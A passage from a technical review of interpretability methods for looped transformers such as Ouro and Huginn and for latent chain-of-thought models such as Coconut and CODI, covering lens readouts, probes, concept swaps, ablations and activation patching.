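In the models with very large states, further iterations hardly changed the prediction. In the smaller of these models, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5.58 after one iteration and 5.59 after four. With the unnormalised readout, it fell from 5.14 to 4.94. Perplexity can therefore level off because the state has become too large for the next update to change its direction, even if the computation is unfinished.

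Sharma and Vu removed the normalisation between iterations that some looped models have. Ouro keeps it, so its state cannot grow from loop to loop in this way. But its readout is also largely insensitive to the state's size. When Sharma and Vu multiplied the final state of the published Ouro-1.4B by factors from 0.1 to 10, its prediction loss barely changed. Researchers who decode a looped model should therefore record the state's size along with the readout.

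### Moving a probe between iterations

A probe may work better at later iterations because the information has become stronger or because the model has changed how it stores that information. Kirin tried to distinguish these explanations in a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Ouro by training probes at one loop and using them unchanged at another. The probes ranked finished candidate answers by quality.

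In the first loop, the probes at layers 8, 16 and 24 chose one of the best answers 40% to 43% of the time, compared with 28% by chance. In the second loop, they did so 56% to 58% of the time. When tested on the fourth loop, a probe trained on the first loop did 11 to 21 percentage points worse than one trained on the fourth. On its own, this gap would suggest that the model changes how it represents answer quality.

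But probes trained on the fourth loop worked almost as well on the first loop as probes trained on the first loop itself. The difference was about 2 points or less at layers 16 and 24, and 4.5 points at layer 8. If the two loops stored the information in unrelated directions, the accuracy of the transferred probes should have fallen to chance. The loops therefore seem to share most of the direction, and the signal in the first loop may be too weak for a probe to learn it accurately.

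Other explanations are possible, including changes in the scale of the states. Some probes trained on shuffled labels also scored above chance, for reasons Kirin could not identify, so part of the weak first-loop result may be spurious. Still, the experiment shows why researchers should test probes from later loops on earlier ones as well as the reverse. Testing only the first loop's probe on later loops would have made a shared representation look like a new one.

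### What a readout curve can support

The way a model is trained can change how early the same information becomes readable. Massoli and colleagues trained small looped models on the details of 20,000 to 100,000 invented people and measured how much each iteration's readout improved on guessing. When training used only the last iteration's prediction, a tuned lens needed between 2.0 and 6.8 iterations to reach 95% of its final score, generally taking longer when there were more people in the training data. When training used every iteration's prediction and gave each iteration its own normalisation, the facts were almost fully readable after the first iteration, although the final scores were nearly the same under both training methods.

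This might help explain why Ouro's predictions settle so much earlier than Huginn's, since Ouro's training used the prediction from every loop and Huginn's used only the last. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Parcae's predictions also settle early although its training used only the last one. Parcae has eight layers before its loop, compared with Huginn's two, so it may do more of the computation before the first iteration.

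A curve is most useful for showing what the model would predict if it stopped at a given point, provided that the model's own output layers can decode the state there. This can help decide when to stop. Olszowiec and colleagues found that Ouro's trained exit gate fired 3.2 to 4.1 iterations after the prediction was fixed. Popescu (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, found that simple rules based on the readout's confidence often matched or beat trained gates. Such a rule still needs testing in runs that actually stop early, because stopping early on one token also changes the states that later tokens attend to.

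A curve can also show that one result becomes readable before another, if the researcher uses the same layer and decoder for both and compares them with unrelated results of the same kind. The model may still have computed them in a different order. Later iterations may also be changing the model's state even when the curve is flat. According to Wang and Reid, Ouro destroys a concept at the end of each loop and derives it again in the next, so the readout at the same point in each loop could stay constant while the model repeats the whole computation.

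## Intervening on depth-recurrent language models

A looped model may store an answer or recompute it each time if the answer stays readable through every iteration. Wang and Reid edited the states of two looped language models to find out which happens. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, edited the state that enters a loop to test whether the same weights can perform different steps.

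### Fitting a lens to each iteration

Wang and Reid fitted Jacobian lenses on the unrolled graphs of two depth-recurrent models, Ouro-2.6B with four loops and Huginn with 16 iterations. For comparison, they used Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary model with 64 separate layers.

Lenses targeting the final state worked poorly in earlier iterations, so Wang and Reid fitted one lens for the end of each Ouro loop. For Huginn, they initially fitted four, with targets spread over its 16 iterations. Each Huginn lens could decode the state only in the one or two iterations before its target. For the prompt "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", "Tokyo" ranked first at iterations 2 and 3 with the lens with the earliest target, at 7 with the next, at 10 and 11 with the third, and at 14 and 15 with the last.

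This short range produced a false trend. Wang and Reid gave the models the prompt "I'm thinking of the largest land animal. What do they eat?" and counted how often words from the answer and related concepts appeared among the top eight tokens at each depth. With the four lenses, the count rose steadily through Huginn's iterations, as if the model were accumulating content. But the later iterations were closer to a lens target, where readouts are stronger. When they added lenses so that every iteration had its own target, the count stayed between 86 and 108 per iteration through the middle of the loop. It was lower in the first iteration (21) and jumped only in the layers after the loop (343). The total rose from 638 to 1,622, and the counted words now appeared in 32 layers that had seemed empty.

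Fitting a separate lens for every iteration may be unnecessary. Two Huginn lenses with targets four iterations apart had a cosine similarity of 0.9991 when compared at equal distances from their targets, but 0.43 when those distances differed by one iteration.

### Swapping a concept in Ouro

By the end of loop 3, Ouro's top prediction matches the final one for 92% of tokens. Harder questions take more loops. For a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" ranks first by the end of loop 1. For a prompt about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the lens shows "boots" and "footwear" in loop 1, and "Italy" doesn't appear until loop 2.

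Wang and Reid repeated the concept swaps that Gurnee and colleagues had tried on Claude. In the middle layers, at every token position, they moved the state's component along the original concept's lens vector over to the new concept's vector. In Qwen the swap succeeded in 42% of 192 trials. In Ouro the result depended on which loops they edited:

| Loops edited | Countries (of 48) | Months (of 48) | Animals (of 48) | Numbers (of 48) | All trials |
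|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 33 | 16 | 24 | 0 | 38% |
| 2 only | 31 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 21% |
| 4 only | 30 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 25% |

Editing only loop 3 succeeded in 29% of trials. The 95% confidence intervals for the three single-loop edits overlap, so their ranking is uncertain, but editing all three loops clearly worked better than editing loop 2 alone.

Early and late edits failed for different reasons. Failed edits to loop 2 took effect at first, but later loops undid them. The new answer had typically reached rank 7 by the end of loop 2, then fell to rank 44 by the end of loop 4 while the original answer returned to first place. No later loop can undo an edit to loop 4, but the original answer already ranked first when that loop began, and failed edits raised the new answer only to a median rank of 11. Edits to loop 3 face a weaker version of both problems. When edits to all three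 loops succeeded, they pushed the original answer down to a median rank of 294.

The average advantage of editing all the loops came from months and animals, since swaps between countries worked about equally well in every condition. Wang and Reid suggest that swaps work better when the lens vectors in a category overlap less. That fits countries (an average cosine of 0.36) and months (0.67), but the vectors for animals (0.39) overlap hardly more than those for countries.

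Doubling the strength of the edit had helped in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in Ouro it lowered the number of successes from 73 to 14. This may be because holding a large change through three loops drives the state far from anything the model normally produces.

Ouro is a carry loop, so it can't recover the original concept by reading the prompt again. Whatever loop 3 uses to rebuild "Italy" must still be in the state at the end of loop 2. An edit along one concept's direction leaves much of the state intact, probably including traces of the words "boot" and "currency", which the next loop can use. Blayney and colleagues measured how widely each layer spreads its attention and found that a single loop of the smaller Ouro model resembles a full pass through a Llama model. This offers some support for the explanation, since each loop may repeat most of the steps from recognising words to choosing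 an answer.

Wang and Reid's claim that Ouro destroys a concept at the boundary between loops rests on a lens map from the middle of loop 2 to the middle of loop 3. Both states contain "Italy", but when the map carried the loop 2 state forward, the "Italy" component of the result was only about a tenth as large as in the actual loop 3 state. The state as a whole kept 27% to 46% of its size. The test covers only what an average linear map can carry, so the information may cross the boundary in a form that the lens does not capture.

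### Removing one direction or ten

An ablation will look harmless if later loops can repair it. Wang and Reid tested this by removing the lens vector of the concept a question was about, such as the country in a question about a capital. They then removed, at each layer and position, the ten lens vectors that best reconstructed the state in an ordinary run. The table shows how many originally correct answers stayed correct. For Huginn, a window is the stretch of iterations that one lens can read.

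| Where they removed the directions | One direction | Ten directions |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro, loops 2, 3 and 4 | 30 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Ouro, loop 2 only | 42 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| Ouro, loop 4 only | 32 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Huginn, last three windows | 17 of 28 | 1 of 28 |
| Huginn, second-to-last window only | 28 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Huginn, last window only | 17 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

Removing a single direction in Ouro's second loop had no effect on these answers, but removing ten destroyed most of them, so testing only one direction would understate the loop's contribution. Wang and Reid conclude that later loops can restore one missing direction but not all ten. Alternatively, other directions in loop 2 may carry the same concept, so that removing one left the concept in place and the later loops had nothing to restore. Checking whether the concept is still readable at the end of loop 2 after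 one direction is removed would help to decide between these explanations.

The controls are stronger for removing one direction than for removing ten. Removing an unrelated word's vector never changed an answer in any of the three models. Removing ten random lens vectors left 37 of Ouro's 42 answers intact, so removing any ten directions does not do the same damage as removing the ten chosen ones. But the chosen vectors make up more of the state than ten random ones do, so some of the damage may come from the size of the change. The size also differs between models. Fifty well-chosen lens vectors account for 21.5% of the variance of Ouro's states but only 4.3% of Qwen's, which may be why Qwen still gave 23 of its 36 answers after losing ten directions.

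### Huginn and the returning prompt

In Huginn, edits mattered only near the end. Swapping concepts in the last window alone changed 25 of 192 answers, as many as swapping them in all three windows. Swapping them in the second-to-last window alone changed 5. Huginn answered only 44% of these questions correctly without edits, so the edits' low success rate partly reflects the model's limited ability to answer them.

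Wang and Reid say that earlier edits fail because the lens's directions are valid only within about two iterations of its target. This can't be the whole explanation, because each earlier window has its own lens and target, so that lens's directions should be valid there. The other likely reason is that the prompt is fed back in and overwrites the edit.

To test whether Huginn depends on receiving the encoded prompt again at each iteration, Wang and Reid left the state alone and weakened the encoded prompt from a chosen iteration onward. When they reduced it to three quarters of its normal strength, the model still predicted its usual next token for at least seven of eight prompts. At a quarter or less, it did so for none, even when the change affected only the last four of the 16 iterations. When they removed the encoded prompt from iteration 8 onward, the median rank of the intermediate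 answer fell from 11 to 2,749 within one iteration, and then to about 40,000, which is no better than chance.

This is a zero ablation, with the usual weakness that the block never received such an input in training. Swapping the prompt avoids this problem. Wang and Reid used three pairs of prompts that differed in one word. Partway through a run on one prompt, they began to supply the encoding of the other. The final answer changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when only the last few iterations received the new prompt. The old answer faded within about two iterations, and the new one ranked near the top within about four.

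Huginn keeps "Tokyo" readable by recomputing it from the prompt, with a memory of about two iterations, much like the earlier scalar loop. The model had computed "Tokyo" by iteration 3, so the answer would have survived the change of prompt at iteration 12 if the state were a lasting store. The swap does not show how Huginn would behave without the prompt if it had been trained to continue after the prompt was removed. Nothing in its actual training required a longer memory.

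### When an early edit persists

Supplying the prompt again does not always undo an edit. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, trained small looped models to simulate a machine that moves between states according to a table. Each prompt contains the table, a starting state and a sequence of up to 32 input symbols, and the models receive the encoded prompt again at every loop. They process one symbol per loop, so the correct state for the eighth symbol first becomes readable after loop 8.

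Zhou and colleagues took pairs of prompts that shared a table and differed only in their first eight symbols. After loop 8, they copied the hidden vector at the eighth symbol from one run into the other. In each of ten models, for all 237 pairs in which the two continuations differed, the predictions for the remaining 24 symbols matched the other prompt's continuation exactly. The ninth position uses the copied vector in the next loop, the tenth uses the result from the ninth, and so on. An early edit can therefore persist if the next position uses it before anything restores the original vector.

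The same study shows that holding a state fixed can itself reduce accuracy. Zhou and colleagues froze each position's vector in the loop where its answer first became readable, without changing the answer. In models that normally kept almost all their answers through 32 extra loops, accuracy on the last symbol fell from 100% to 4.1%. Freezing each vector two loops later left accuracy at 99.8%. Even after a readout gives the right answer, the vector evidently needs further updates before later positions can use it. Experiments that hold an edit through several iterations therefore need a control that holds the unedited state, to measure the damage from holding alone. The risk is probably smaller in the Ouro experiments, which fixed single directions rather than whole states.

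### What the comparison of Ouro and Huginn can support

Wang and Reid trace the differences between Ouro and Huginn to the fact that only Ouro's training scores a prediction between iterations. They also link this to a difference in what the models can report. They injected a concept unrelated to the prompt and asked each model what it was thinking of. Ouro ranked the injected concept first 31% of the time, while Huginn never placed any of 97 concepts in its top 100. The strongest injection of "lightning" moved the word from rank 7,524 to rank 8 in Ouro, but only from 15,969 to 3,151 in Huginn. But when the researchers replaced a concept the model was already about to name, the replacement reached the top five answers in 98% of trials in Huginn, compared with 80% in Ouro.

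These comparisons involve one pretrained model of each kind. Ouro and Huginn differ in how they were trained, whether the prompt is fed back in, how large the loop is and how often it runs, so any of these differences could explain the results. Qwen, which has no loop, also failed to report injected concepts. Wang and Reid repeated the experiments on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which had further training in reasoning, and got similar results. Swaps succeeded in 35% of trials when all three loops were edited and in 17% when only loop 2 was. Removing one direction in loop 2 left 37 of 38 answers intact, while removing ten directions left 4 intact. The pattern persisted after further training, but this model started from the same weights, so it isn't an independent test. Separating the causes would require training matched models that differ in only one respect.

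### Making one block take one step or two

Wu and colleagues tested whether a transformer that uses the same weights in every iteration also performs the same step in every iteration. Their small models repeat a block of two layers to follow paths in a graph. The prompt lists ten nodes and the single node that each one leads to, then gives a starting node and a number of steps. On the ring 0 → 1 → … → 9 → 0, eight steps from node 0 lead to node 8. Training rewards only the final answer.

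Wu and colleagues decoded the state after each loop and found that some models advanced one node per loop and others two. A model with six loops for eight steps had to mix the two speeds. In one such model, the most common prediction advanced two nodes in each of the first two loops and one node in each of the remaining four.

To find out whether the incoming state determines the speed, Wu and colleagues froze this model and inserted a learned map $J$ before one extra loop of the block $F$:

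$$h_{t+1}=F(J(h_t)),\qquad J(h)=h(D+AB)+b$$

Here $D$ is a diagonal matrix, $AB$ is a matrix of rank 48, and $b$ is a fixed vector. They trained one map to make the extra loop move one node past the eight-step answer, and another to make it move two. On the ring, the targets are nodes 9 and 0. On new graphs, the first map produced its target 99.6% of the time, compared with 48.2% without a map, and the second produced its target 98.2% of the time. The block's weights and the state before the map were the same in both cases.

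The worry with training a map, as with training a direction to swap, is that it might do the computation itself. But the map acts on each token separately, so it cannot look up an edge stored at another position. And when Wu and colleagues applied two maps in a row and read the answer after the second, before the block ran, the answer was right only 0.7% of the time.

They also tested whether the maps depend on what the block has learned. They trained five pairs of models from the same starting weights, training one model in each pair only on the final answer and the other to advance one node in every loop. The one-step map worked 100% of the time in the step-by-step models and 66.5% of the time in the final-answer models. The two-step map worked 13.2% of the time in the step-by-step models and 50.5% in the final-answer models, and it worked better in the final-answer model in all five pairs.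 This suggests that the maps mostly select operations the block already has, though a different kind of map might still make the step-by-step models take two steps.

The control weakens quickly as the maps are applied repeatedly. Applying the one-step map before each of two extra loops gave the right node 93.6% of the time, but with three applications this fell to 56.3%. After eight applications, random mixtures of the two maps did no better than guessing among ten nodes. Applying the one-step map and then the two-step map succeeded 65.3% of the time, and the reverse order 74.5%, although both should end at the same node. The maps therefore do more than set a number of steps, and they leave states that the block handles less well.

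### Patching attention patterns and head outputs

Patching a head's output replaces both where the head attends and what it copies from there. If $\alpha$ is the attention pattern and $V$ contains the values available at each position, the head's output is $\alpha V$. Wu and colleagues patched the two parts separately between runs on different graphs:

$$\text{pattern patch: } \alpha_1V_2\qquad\qquad \text{output patch: } \alpha_1V_1$$

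Suppose run 1 is at node C, and its graph leads from C to D. Run 2 is at node A, and its graph leads from A to B and from C to E. Without a patch, run 2 should answer B. If the researcher patches in the head's whole output from run 1, the answer should become D, because the patch carries the result of run 1's lookup. If the researcher patches in only the attention pattern, the head should attend to C's entry but read it from run 2's own graph, which gives E. Neither run would produce E by itself, so an answer of E would show more than that the patch had some effect.

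In three graph models, patching the pattern of a single head gave E in 77.8% of cases, and patching its output gave D in 80.9%. Wu and colleagues repeated the test in Ouro-2.6B with sentences such as "Alice passes the letter to Bob" and questions about who holds the letter after a number of steps. They fine-tuned the model on this task and trained a map to act before loops 2 to 4. They then patched 16 heads in loop 4, which they had chosen using separate examples. Patching the patterns gave E in 71.1% of 256 pairs, and patching the outputs gave D in 93.8%.

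As a control, they patched the same heads with their patterns from another loop. This never produced E. The answer stayed the same in 137 cases, and in nearly all the others the model gave an answer that neither graph predicted. Patching the correct loop's patterns into 16 neighbouring heads changed almost nothing. An experimenter who recorded Ouro's attention without separating the loops could therefore have concluded that these heads do not determine where the model attends.

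Attention patterns also carry much of the effect of the learned maps. On eight-step questions, Ouro answered 251 of 256 correctly with its map and none without it. Patching only the attention patterns from the run with the map into the run without it produced 248 correct answers, while the reverse patch reduced the score to zero. Placing patterns from loop 2 in loop 4 also gave a score of zero. In the graph models, the effect transferred only partially. Patterns from the run with the one-step map raised accuracy without the map from 39.2% to 61.6%.

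Both runs in these last tests had the same prompt, which makes the result easier to overinterpret. A pattern that points to the right sentence in loop 4 already reflects the search through the earlier steps, so transplanting it can supply the search's result without the search. The transplant shows where the model reads its answer, but not how it found that place. The test with two different graphs is better evidence about what the heads do.

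### Stable patterns and changing targets

The same head can thus read a different entry, and contribute to a different step, when a different state enters the block. This seems to conflict with the evidence that heads keep their attention patterns across iterations. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) adds to that evidence with a model that repeats five blocks six times. Each of its 100 heads kept a similar spread of attention throughout. One head gave 88% of its attention to the preceding token in the first iteration.

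Such measures cannot detect most of what Wu and colleagues changed, because a head that attends only to C's entry concentrates its attention just as much as one that attends only to A's. Blayney and colleagues compared attention weights position by position, but averaged over heads. Wu and colleagues patched 16 of Ouro-2.6B's 768 heads, about 2%, and a change in so few would hardly affect an average.

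In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained small looped models on prompts with a starting entity and a list of relations to follow. In one of their two designs, a head at the answer position attends to the next relation in the list, so its target moves forward one token in every loop. The head's rule is stable across loops, but its target and the information it copies change.

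The head uses the state to select the next relation. Liang and colleagues found a direction that separates relations the model has yet to use from those it has already used. When they gave the 14th relation the state it normally has two loops after the model uses it, the head skipped that relation and the accuracy of that step fell to 9.4%. Adding the direction back restored accuracy to its normal 93.8%, while adding a random direction of the same length had no effect. The models had trained only on shorter lists.

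A head's role in a looped model is best described as a rule that depends on the state the head receives. Patching the head at one iteration tests that rule on only one kind of state. If the head's attention statistics are stable across iterations, the rule is more likely to hold at the others too, but the statistics do not show which token the head will select there or what it will copy.

It is uncertain how far this extends to language models in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues chose their three graph models because their readouts showed both one-step and two-step movement, and in other models trained the same way, two one-step maps in a row succeeded as rarely as 17.7% of the time. Their Ouro patching results come from a single fine-tuned checkpoint. Some heads may also change more than their target. A block with two layers could take two steps by looking up one edge in each layer, and a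 first-layer head would then do a lookup when the block takes two steps but not when it takes one. Wu and colleagues switched between one and two steps by patching the second layer's patterns, which changed the answer to the other map's target in 65.9% of cases in one direction and 78.5% in the other, so the first layer's part in the choice remains unclear.

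## Reasoning carried through successive positions

Even an ordinary language model repeats a computation when it writes, running the whole network once per token and using each new token as input for the next run. When the model writes out its reasoning before the answer, that text is called a chain of thought. Some experimental models instead feed back a hidden state, called a latent thought, as the next input. In both cases, each repetition adds a new position, and later positions can still read all the earlier ones. An intervention on one step may therefore have no effect because the model gets the same information from another position.

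### Coconut and CODI

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". After reading the question, the model takes the final hidden state at the last position and uses it as the input vector for the next position. An ordinary model would choose a word there and look up its embedding. If $E(x)$ is the embedded question and $F$ is the network's state at the last position, then

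$$h_t=F\big(E(x),e_1,\dots,e_t\big),\qquad e_{t+1}=g(h_t)$$

In Coconut, $g$ leaves the state unchanged. After a fixed number of thoughts, a marker switches the model back to words.

Training starts with written reasoning and replaces it in stages. At stage $k$, thoughts replace the first $k$ written steps, with two thoughts per step in arithmetic and one in logic. The loss is computed only on the remaining words, so training favors thoughts that help the model predict those words, whether or not the thoughts resemble the steps they replaced.

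CODI, which Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, proposed, trains one model in two roles. As teacher, the model reads the written reasoning. As student, it produces six latent thoughts, which pass through a small trained network before they re-enter the model. Besides the usual prediction losses, training pulls the student's states toward the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KD}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{\ell=1}^{M}\left|h^{\ell}_{\text{teacher}}-h^{\ell}_{\text{student}}\right|$$

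The sum covers the model's $M$ layers but only one position, the colon in "The answer is:", so nothing directly constrains what any single thought contains. With GPT-2 small, CODI scored 43.7% on GSM8k's school maths problems, almost the same as written reasoning (44.1%). Hao and colleagues' Coconut scored 34.1%, and a model that answered directly scored 16.5%.

### Routes around the thoughts

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so the longest path from the question through six thoughts to the answer passes through 84 layers. But the answer position can also attend directly to the question, because the model still stores the keys and values it computed there, and that path takes only 12 layers. If 12 layers are enough for the task, nothing in training favors the longer path.

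Hao and colleagues' results suggest that staged training accounts for nearly all of Coconut's gain on logic problems. Their ProsQA dataset gives statements about invented categories, such as "every lempus is a rorpus", and the model has to find a chain of them that leads to the right conclusion. Coconut answered 97.0% of the questions correctly. With the same staged training, accuracy was 96.6% when fixed "pause" tokens replaced the fed-back states, and 95.5% with neither. Models trained without the stages scored about 77%, with or without written reasoning. On GSM8k, Coconut scored 34.1%, the pause-token version 24.1% and the version with neither 21.6%, which suggests that feeding the state back does help with arithmetic.

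Other studies removed or disturbed the thoughts of trained models. According to *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking*, Coconut reaches 96.6% without latent tokens, by extracting the answer directly from the question. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, found that on logic datasets both Coconut and CODI could give the same answers without their thoughts. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, also argue that Coconut relies on shortcuts, since its performance holds up when its thoughts are disturbed.

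### Search and scratchpad patterns in the controls

Hao and colleagues interpreted Coconut's thoughts as a search that keeps several paths open. They compared it to breadth-first search, which explores all branches one level at a time. To examine this, they stopped the model after one or more thoughts, made it continue in words, and recorded the probability of each possible next category. In one example, the most likely category after the first thought was "lempus", with a probability of 0.33. After the second, it was "rorpus", on a different branch, with a probability of 0.87.

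In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) asked whether the pattern depends on feeding thoughts back into the model. They trained Coconut and CODI alongside two main controls. One used pause tokens with Coconut's staged training. The other was a Coconut model with a perturbed curriculum, in which 30% of training steps came from a stage other than the current one.

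The pause-token model showed the same search-like pattern. Aswal and colleagues measured how evenly probability was spread over the candidates, from 0 (all on one) to 1 (even). Between the first and fourth thoughts, this measure fell from 0.47 to 0.14 in Coconut and from 0.51 to 0.13 with pause tokens. By the fourth thought, the top candidate led to the right target in 93% of cases in Coconut and 97% with pause tokens. In the model with the perturbed curriculum, which does feed its thoughts back, this percentage fell from 91% to 71%.

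The pattern is therefore not evidence that feeding the state back produces a search. The pause-token model may still search, but it would have to do so within its 12 layers.

For arithmetic, the rival interpretation is that the thoughts store intermediate results. Aswal and colleagues decoded each thought with the logit lens and counted how often the result was a number from the correct working. In CODI, the rate was between 70% and 75% at every other position and at most 0.5% at the positions between them. But a weaker alternation also appeared in a model trained only on written reasoning when they inserted thought positions, which it had never seen in training. The pause-token model had a higher average rate than CODI (62.1% against 41.5%) but solved fewer problems (26.4% against 41.8%).

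The result for Llama-3.2-1B fits the scratchpad interpretation even less well. With inserted thought positions, the original model, which had no training in latent reasoning, produced a number from the working 30.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% for CODI.

Aswal and colleagues also note that at later positions, the decoded numbers rarely follow the order of the written steps. This is a weaker objection, because many problems have only a few steps and the last thoughts have no step to match. Attention was no better a guide, because untrained models also placed a substantial share of their attention on the inserted positions.

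### Removing the thoughts

Aswal and colleagues then removed all the thoughts at test time. The table gives GPT-2's accuracy on 500 ProsQA questions and 1,319 GSM8k problems.

| Model | Graph, with thoughts | Graph, without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, perturbed curriculum | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
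| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

On the graph task, removing the thoughts hurt only the perturbed model, and only slightly. In arithmetic, Coconut lost most of its accuracy without them, falling to 7.7%. That is less than half of what Hao and colleagues' GPT-2 scored when they trained it to answer directly, so part of the drop may come from Coconut being unused to input without thoughts, which the final stages of its training always included.

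The perturbed model did better at arithmetic without its thoughts, solving 184 problems only without them and 74 only with them. Removing the thoughts may prompt it to write out its reasoning steps, because its training kept returning to stages in which some or all of the steps were in words. Its accuracy without thoughts, 39.1%, is close to the 41.9% of the model trained on written reasoning. Reading the text it generates would show whether this explanation is right. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the thoughts from the same kind of model slightly lowered its accuracy, from 51.7% to 49.4%.

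### Patching thoughts one at a time and together

A model that does well without its thoughts may still be influenced by them when they are there. To measure this, Aswal and colleagues adapted causal tracing, with a problem that has a different answer as the corrupted run. These are the shares of the gap between the corrupted and original output probabilities that each patch closed in arithmetic, calculated from the average divergences:

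| States restored | Coconut | Coconut, perturbed curriculum | CODI | Pause tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole question | 52% | 50% | 60% | 54% |
| Most effective single thought | 40% | 36% | 23% | 15% |
| All six thoughts | 69% | 64% | 48% | 43% |

Restoring all six thoughts together had a much larger effect than restoring any one of them. In Coconut, it also had a larger effect than restoring the question, so the thoughts can override a question that calls for a different answer. The individual effects of Coconut's six thoughts add up to 181%, compared with 69% when all six are restored together. Divergences need not add up even for independent causes, but the excess suggests that the thoughts carry overlapping information. The model can also use a restored thought when it computes later ones. Patching only the last thought closed 7% of the gap, so a study limited to that patch would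 have missed nearly all of the thoughts' joint effect.

Restoring the perturbed model's thoughts closed 64% of the gap, but the model solved more problems without them. A strong patching effect therefore does not mean that the thoughts help.

On the graph task, restoring the question closed 90% of the gap in Coconut, and restoring all six thoughts closed 7%. To test whether the thoughts could influence the answer at all, Aswal and colleagues identified the directions to which the loss was most sensitive, about 12 of the 768 dimensions. Removing these directions did no harm, but multiplying the thoughts' components along them by 100 changed 34.4% of the answers, compared with 1.2% for random directions. The random control made the larger change to the thoughts, since 12 random directions would hold about 12% of a thought's length and the chosen ones held only 2.6%, so size does not explain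 the difference. No real question produces thoughts amplified this way, so the test shows that later positions can respond to the thoughts, but not that they do so in an ordinary run.

In arithmetic, the effect appeared without amplification. Removing the sensitive directions lowered Coconut's accuracy from 35.7% to 9.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 34.6%. Aswal and colleagues conclude that models use thoughts to varying degrees.

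They also tracked how the thoughts changed from step to step. In GPT-2, Coconut's thoughts barely changed on the graph task but did change in arithmetic, which seemed to match how much they mattered in each task. This pattern did not hold in Llama, where Coconut's arithmetic thoughts also barely changed, yet removing them cut accuracy from 33.2% to 12.1%. According to Aswal and colleagues, *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), another causal study of the two methods, found that some steps had more influence than others.

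### What remains of the scratchpad

The best evidence for a scratchpad comes from Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* They studied a CODI model based on Llama-3.2-1B on three-step problems and found that it stored the two intermediate values in the third and fifth of its six thoughts. They used patching and probes as well as the logit lens, so their finding can stand even though lens readouts fail to distinguish CODI from the controls. It also fits the result that removing CODI's thoughts has a large effect on arithmetic.

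The evidence for shortcuts is strongest on logic problems, which the models can evidently answer in a single pass. The two readings therefore mostly concern different tasks and conflict less than they seem to. The location of the stored values is less certain and may depend on details of training. When Aswal and colleagues trained CODI on the same base model, numbers from the intermediate steps appeared mainly at the first, fourth and seventh of the seven states they decoded.

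Swapping a single value would test the scratchpad interpretation more directly. In (3 + 4) × 2 − 5, the intermediate values are 7 and 14 and the answer is 9. In (4 + 6) × 3 − 1, the first intermediate value is 10 and the answer is 29. A researcher could replace the thought that should hold 7 in the first run with the thought that should hold 10 from the second, then let the later thoughts recompute. If the model reads its scratchpad, it should answer 10 × 2 − 5 = 15, which is not the answer to either problem. An answer of 9 would suggest that the model recomputed the answer from the question.

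### Intervening on written reasoning

A written chain of thought can be read without a decoder, but a readable step may not influence the answer. Suppose a model writes, "Three boxes of 4 pens make 12. With the 5 loose pens, that makes 17. The answer is 17." There are several ways to test whether the first sentence influences the answer.

| Intervention | What it measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
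| Change 12 to 13 and let the model continue | The total effect of the change, including every later word | The model may notice the error and correct it |
| Change 12 to 13 and keep the later text | The effect that does not depend on rewriting later sentences | The later text contradicts the change |
| Delete the sentence and let the model write another | The effect of this sentence compared with what the model might have written instead | Results vary between samples |
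| Block attention to the sentence | How much later positions read its stored states | Later sentences may repeat its content |
| Patch its stored states and keep the text | The effect of the states apart from the words | The states may not fit the text |

The first two tests can give opposite results. If the model continues freely from 13, it may write 18, but if the second sentence still contains 17, the answer will probably stay at 17, even though the first sentence helped produce that answer. When a free continuation also ends in 17, the model may have corrected the error, much as later layers can compensate for an ablation.

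Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model write replacement sentences instead of planting errors. They generate many continuations from the point where a sentence begins, keep those whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original, and compare their final answers with the answers that follow the original sentence. The sentences with the largest effects, which they call thought anchors, tend to state a plan or express doubt about earlier work.

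Sampling limits how small an effect this method can detect. If about half of the answers are right and each condition has 100 continuations, the difference between the two accuracies has a standard error of about 7 points. A sentence must change accuracy by roughly 14 points to stand out from chance. In a chain of 100 sentences, about five would pass that test even if none of them affected accuracy.

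Bogdan and colleagues also block attention to one sentence at a time and measure how the model's predictions change in each later sentence. This requires no sampling because the text stays fixed, and it shows which earlier sentences each later one depends on. But it misses a sentence's influence when the text repeats that sentence's information. In the example, the last sentence can copy 17 from the second without attending to the first. Blocking also changes how much the heads attend to the rest of the text. If 60% of a head's attention was on the blocked sentence and the softmax redistributes that share, the weight on everything else grows by a factor of 2.5.

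### Patching from one reasoning step at a time

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) looked for the attention heads through which written reasoning improves the answer. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 short maths problems, once with an example that reasoned in steps and once with an example that only gave an answer. For every token of the written reasoning, they patched each head's output into the run without reasoning, at the position just after "The answer is".

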